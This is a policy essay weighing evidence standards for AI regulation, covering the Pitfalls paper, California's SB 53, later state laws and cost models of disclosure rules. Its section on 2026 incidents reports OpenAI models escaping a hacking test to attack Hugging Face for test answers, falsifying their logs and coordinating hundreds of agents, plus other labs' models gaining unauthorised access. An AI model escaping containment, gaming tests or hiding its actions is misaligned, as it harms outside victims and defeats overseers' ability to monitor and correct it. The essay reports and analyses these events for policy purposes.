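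He asks for much less evidence when the conclusion is reassuring. He writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" and that the best policy may turn out to be investing in it aggressively. His better argument is that some past warnings about AI were wrong. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet he notes that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also says that nobody had found a meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election. The tobacco comparison leaves out false alarms like these, though they are poor guides to what later models can do.

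Casado's essay comes close to the misuse that Casper's group feared. He calls for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", and nothing in the essay shows bad faith. But he doesn't propose requiring companies to supply the information that such research would need.

### The signatories' company ties

Casper and colleagues also write that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the statement did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). Future AI rules might affect all of these companies, and Casper and colleagues say the omission fails to meet standards for ethical disclosure in research.

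The text that Bommasani and colleagues dated 24 September 2024 does list only universities and research institutes as affiliations. In October, according to the Pitfalls paper, the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. The note did not name the companies. When the group restated its position in *Science* in July 2025, it listed company roles for Li, Liang and Stoica, as well as some that the Pitfalls paper had not mentioned, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia. It listed no company role for Varoquaux, or for Pineau, who had left Meta by then. Casper's group kept the charge in its September revision and did not mention the newer list.

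The criticism about disclosure is sound, because policymakers reading a statement that urges caution about legislation should know that some of the statement's authors run companies the legislation might cover. But this does not show that those interests shaped the argument. The statement supported transparency requirements for advanced models, and the 2025 restatement asked governments to impose them on major companies, which is not an obvious way to protect the authors' businesses.

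### Uncertainty as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues' central claim in the Pitfalls paper is that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but that for process rules "the exact opposite applies". They compare food law, where banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition facts on packaging is a process rule. A government unsure whether an ingredient is harmful has reason to hesitate over a ban, but the same doubt makes it more useful to know which products contain the ingredient.

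Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, a restriction that prevents it would cost 50, and the chance of the catastrophe without the restriction is either 1 percent or 10 percent, with equal probability. A government that must decide now would use the average, 5.5 percent, and adopt the restriction for an expected gain of 5 (0.055 × 1,000 − 50). If it could first learn the true figure, it would adopt the restriction only if the chance was 10 percent, for a gain of 50. Its expected gain would then be 25 (0.5 × 50), so the information is worth 20. A reporting rule that revealed the figure in time would be worthwhile if it cost less than 20. The rule would be worth nothing if the government already knew the figure.

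Real reports would rarely settle the question so clearly. A rule that produces uninformative paperwork is a burden with no benefit, and even good information is useless if it arrives after the harm or if officials ignore it. So the argument supports process rules that are likely to uncover something useful in time, and the case for any particular rule requires some evidence that it will do so.

### Fifteen objectives and seven governments

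Casper and colleagues list fifteen regulatory goals that they consider worth adopting whatever the main risks turn out to be. One is a public institute to study risks and evaluate systems. Nine concern what developers must report or document:

- registration of their most advanced systems, including those they keep for internal use
- each system's intended uses, behaviour and scale
- their own risk assessments
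- risk assessments by independent outsiders
- plans for reducing risks to society
- uses and effects after release
- security measures
- computing resources
- procedures for shutting a system down, if they have any

Two more goals would subject these documents to scrutiny. One would give authorities the full documents and the public redacted copies, and the other would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

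The authors then checked seven governments against the list. The table below counts their ratings as of February 2025.

| Government | Fully met | Partly met | Proposed only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

These ratings cover laws as written, so they count the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act even though most of the duties in those acts had not yet taken effect. They also give a research institute the same weight as a content label, and they are now out of date, partly because California has since passed SB 53. Canada, Britain and the United States had each met only the goal of setting up a public institute, so none of them had a national law in force that required developers to produce any of the listed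 documents. No government had met the goal of letting courts compare developers' documents, which is central to the paper's account of how the system would change companies' behaviour.

### Documents that a court can read

In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so an engineer who emails a supervisor about a dangerous design may be creating evidence against the company. The Pitfalls paper quotes legal advice that warns businesses about this. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. Ford's internal documents had helped the plaintiffs. Cases like this may lead companies to fix more defects but also to put less in writing.

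A legal duty to document risks forces a company to record the dangers it finds. The company knows that a judge may later ask what it did about them, so dealing with them becomes the safer course. If courts can also compare developers, a company whose tests are much weaker than its competitors' will look careless. Casper and colleagues hope this would start a "race to the top" in safety practice. They call the effect the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D.

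The incentive is plausible, but developers could weaken it. A company that must write down what it finds can look less hard, and its lawyers can draft reports that admit nothing. Independent assessors would help with both problems if they had enough access to run their own tests. Comparing a company with its competitors works only if at least one of them tests thoroughly. If they all test lightly, a defendant can cite the others to argue that it met the normal standard.

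### Burdens and slippery slopes

Casper and colleagues argue that their fifteen goals would not overburden developers, because process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Hiscott makes the same point about these commitments and adds that large technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before, so a law would partly require them to do what they have already promised.

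The paper gives no cost estimates, and its reply is most convincing for the companies from which a government would learn least. If a developer already assesses its models and publishes the results, requiring it to do so adds little cost and reveals little. A developer that does neither would reveal more, but it would also have more to build and pay for, and it may be much smaller than Google. The documents also make a company more likely to lose a lawsuit, as the authors intend. Losing one could cost far more than the paperwork, but the authors leave this risk out when they call the burden light.

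The other objection is that information gathered under process rules will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but reply that lawmakers would still have to decide on those restrictions, and would do so because the new evidence had persuaded them. They argue that objecting to this amounts to saying that a democratic society needs protection from information about the products it uses. Hiscott adds that any such restriction would require a new law, with its own debate.

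This is a good answer if the evidence is balanced, but almost everything on the list would record dangers, failures and precautions. Only the reports on use after release would be likely to cover much of a model's benefits, or what people would lose if a government restricted it. Casper's group warns that officials who rely on the available evidence will neglect whatever nobody measured, and under these rules that could include the benefits of AI.

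## What the laws and events since 2025 show

The 2024 statement called for a high standard of evidence but did not define evidence. Nine months later, Bommasani and colleagues defined it in the California Report. Because AI lacks medicine's scientific foundations, they accept any systematic analysis that pays careful attention to new scientific knowledge and its context. Their evidence includes predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harms that have already occurred.

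Under this definition, Wiener's warnings about SB 1047 would at least have counted as evidence, and the lack of a mass-casualty event would not have ended the argument. It is still unclear how much weight a simulation should get compared with an observed harm.

The report also recommended "multiple forms of evidence-generating policy", an idea Casper's group had pressed four months earlier. Most of its proposals, such as compulsory disclosure and protection for outside testers, reappeared in the *Science* article six weeks later. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and independent checks of the companies' claims. The report called this approach "trust but verify". Li co-led the work, and Liang and Song advised on it. Counting Bommasani, at least four signatories of the 2024 statement had therefore helped to write a case for compulsory disclosure.

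### SB 53 and the fifteen goals

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its opening findings mention the California Report and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, was the California Report's other lead writer.

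The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models also pass a compute threshold. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the final bill that the law sets no specific standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage the risk, but no official decides whether their methods are good enough.

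The table compares SB 53 with the fifteen goals in the Pitfalls paper. The ratings are approximate.

| Goal | Does SB 53 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Public institute to study AI risk | No |
| Registration of the most advanced systems | No |
| Account of each system's uses, behaviour and scale | Partly, through a high-level report on each new model |
| Developer's own risk assessment | Yes, in summary |
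| Independent risk assessment | No, though large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Plan for reducing risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| Uses and effects after release | Partly, through incident reports |
| Security measures | Yes |
| Computing resources | No |
| Shutdown procedures | No |
| Full documents for the state, redacted ones for the public | Partly, since the state receives some confidential summaries |
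| Comparison of developers' documents in court | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No, but a separate California law requires watermarks |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Partly, for a narrow set of incidents |

Lawmakers had considered some of the missing items. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that required annual outside audits and made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The final version dropped both requirements, reduced the penalties and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrower protections to late amendments.

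Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the result of SB 53 as "disclosure of intentions". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws of the same type. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The registration requirement goes some way towards the register that Casper's group wanted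 in the Pitfalls paper, but it covers companies rather than systems.

Illinois's SB 315 fills a larger gap by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to do so. But the audits start in 2028, more than three years after Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required audits from 2026.

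### What the first year revealed

The public cannot easily judge how well SB 53 works because much of what it produces is confidential. Under the bill text published by the California Legislature, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from public records requests. Large developers send the risk summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An incident report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, so a company could comply fully without telling officials much.

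In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's new AI safety law, with its latest model release. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

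Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study with Singer as its lead writer. They see SB 53 as a critical first step that eases the evidence dilemma by producing information for later laws. They also write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law meant to generate evidence needs these two things most. The study lists its contributors' later jobs, which matter given the earlier complaint about undisclosed ties. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

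The published frameworks are easier to check. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

In the eight revisions for which companies gave an account, they failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent). For 134 of these, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment involved but left readers to find the change. It did not mention the other 118 at all. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70 percent) than a strengthening (52 percent). For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated one danger threshold with a doubling of the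 pace of AI research over 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with a vaguer reference to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. This requirement seems to have made little difference. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse. Zhu argues that a justification gives readers the reason for a change without telling them what changed. A duty to list every material change and its direction would remedy this.

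The exact percentages are uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, no second person coded the changes independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding still matters for Illinois, because auditors who read only the current framework would accept each unannounced weakening as the new baseline.

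### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its testing. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

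SB 53 did not bring the Hugging Face attack to light. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model dangerously deceives its developer outside a test. Lawmakers had a sensible reason to exempt tests, since a laboratory that deliberately provokes bad behaviour should not have to report every time it succeeds, but this test harmed another company.

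The state's reading of the law is somewhat debatable. Investigators found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. But the law also requires that the deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which officials could reasonably doubt. A reporting duty that depends on such distinctions is a poor way to learn about new kinds of failure.

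Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased, but it would have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

He also said, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," but the attack only partly supports that. It is strong evidence that models can escape their developers' control and harm outsiders, which critics had called hypothetical in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the far larger harms that SB 1047 was written to prevent. Lofgren and her fellow representative Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

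MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue instead, in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, that rules that apply when the public receives a model would have come too late, because these models had not been released. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. The same problem affects tests before release, which both Bommasani's and Casper's groups recommend, because the test can be the source of the danger.

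### What outsiders could check

The computer scientist Thorsten Holz gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents but wrote that outsiders had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened" (Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*). This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face discovered that it had been attacked. But it could not see the test that led to the attack, and a victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack at all.

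OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report in late August revealed, among other things, that about 1,200 of the AI agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. However, OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

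*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) is about how to make outside evaluation useful now that leading companies have committed to allowing it. An evaluator's access has to cover the question a regulator needs answered, and in this case the company chose the questions.

Even evaluators who could choose their own questions would be testing models that can distinguish a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that evaluators therefore need to study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Otherwise, an honest evaluator could tell a government that it found no problems in a model that has them.

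### From disclosure to limits

The incidents quickly changed the politics of regulation. By 25 August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. LAist called this a revival of parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also told the agencies to speed up two new laws on auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

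The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting recommendations of 18 November, which go well beyond disclosure. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Alondra Nelson, who signed the 2024 statement, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, though she may not support all of them.

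The evidence supports some of these proposals more directly than others. Incidents in which models broke out of tests directly support standards on containment and a way to shut models down. They support a cap on self-improvement only indirectly, and the case for that cap is still based mostly on forecasts. A legislature that adopts the cap will have to decide how far to trust those forecasts, much as California's did with SB 1047.

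The evidence came too late to help Hugging Face, but early enough for lawmakers to respond before anything worse happens, if they act soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass unless they include an urgency clause, which Moses notes needs a two-thirds vote. Without one, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is close to the 24-month delay that Transformer warned about in 2024.

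### How much evidence, and who must supply it

Both groups now support compulsory disclosure, incident reports and protection for people who expose problems. They have not agreed on how much evidence would justify a substantive limit, such as a ban on releasing a model, or on who should have to produce that evidence. Bommasani's group dropped its demand for a high standard of evidence without proposing another standard. Casper's group would carefully weigh the benefits and drawbacks of such limits, but it has not said what a government should do if the evidence never emerges.

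An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a harm would cost 100 and is real with probability p. A restriction costs 20 and prevents it. A disclosure rule costs 1 and reveals the truth in time with probability q. If the rule reveals that the harm is real, the government adopts the restriction. If the rule reveals nothing in time, the government has done nothing and bears the risk. The expected cost of disclosure is then

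1 + q × 20p + (1 − q) × 100p = 1 + 100p − 80pq.

| Policy | Expected cost if p = 0.1 | Expected cost if p = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | 10 | 30 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 20 |
| Require disclosure | 11 − 8q | 31 − 24q |

When p is 0.1, disclosure has the lowest expected cost if q exceeds 0.125, so even a mediocre reporting law is worth having and restricting at once is a mistake. When p is 0.3, disclosure beats an immediate restriction only if q exceeds about 0.46, so someone who thinks the harm fairly likely needs a good reporting law before agreeing to wait for its results. Two people who agree on all the costs could still disagree about restrictions because they hold different views of p, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

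They could also disagree about q. SB 53's first year does not give a value for q, but the narrow definition of an incident, the confidential summaries and the unannounced changes to frameworks all make it lower than it could be. Fixing these problems would raise q and strengthen the case for waiting, so people who oppose early restrictions have a particular reason to want stricter disclosure.

The result also depends on what the government does when a company doesn't answer. Suppose p is 0.3 and the government can see that the disclosure rule has failed in time to restrict models. If it then restricts by default, the expected loss from disclosure falls to 21 − 14q, and disclosure is better than an immediate restriction once q exceeds about 0.07. The default would also give developers a reason to produce evidence, since they could no longer avoid restrictions by staying silent. This moves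 part of the burden of proof onto them, as the strong form of the precautionary principle would, but only after they have had a chance to answer. An if-then commitment could include such a default by treating a missing test result as a trigger.

The model assumes that a disclosure is either true or absent, but a misleading test could persuade a government to drop a restriction it needs. It treats q as independent of the danger, though the companies with the most to hide may reveal the least. It also leaves out any safety improvements companies make because they have to write risks down. Finally, it assumes that a restriction has a fixed cost and always works, but restrictions can fail, push development elsewhere or protect large companies from competitors, and they may be hard to repeal once an industry has adapted to them. Delay can also be hard to reverse, because a government cannot recall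 an AI model whose weights are already on the internet.
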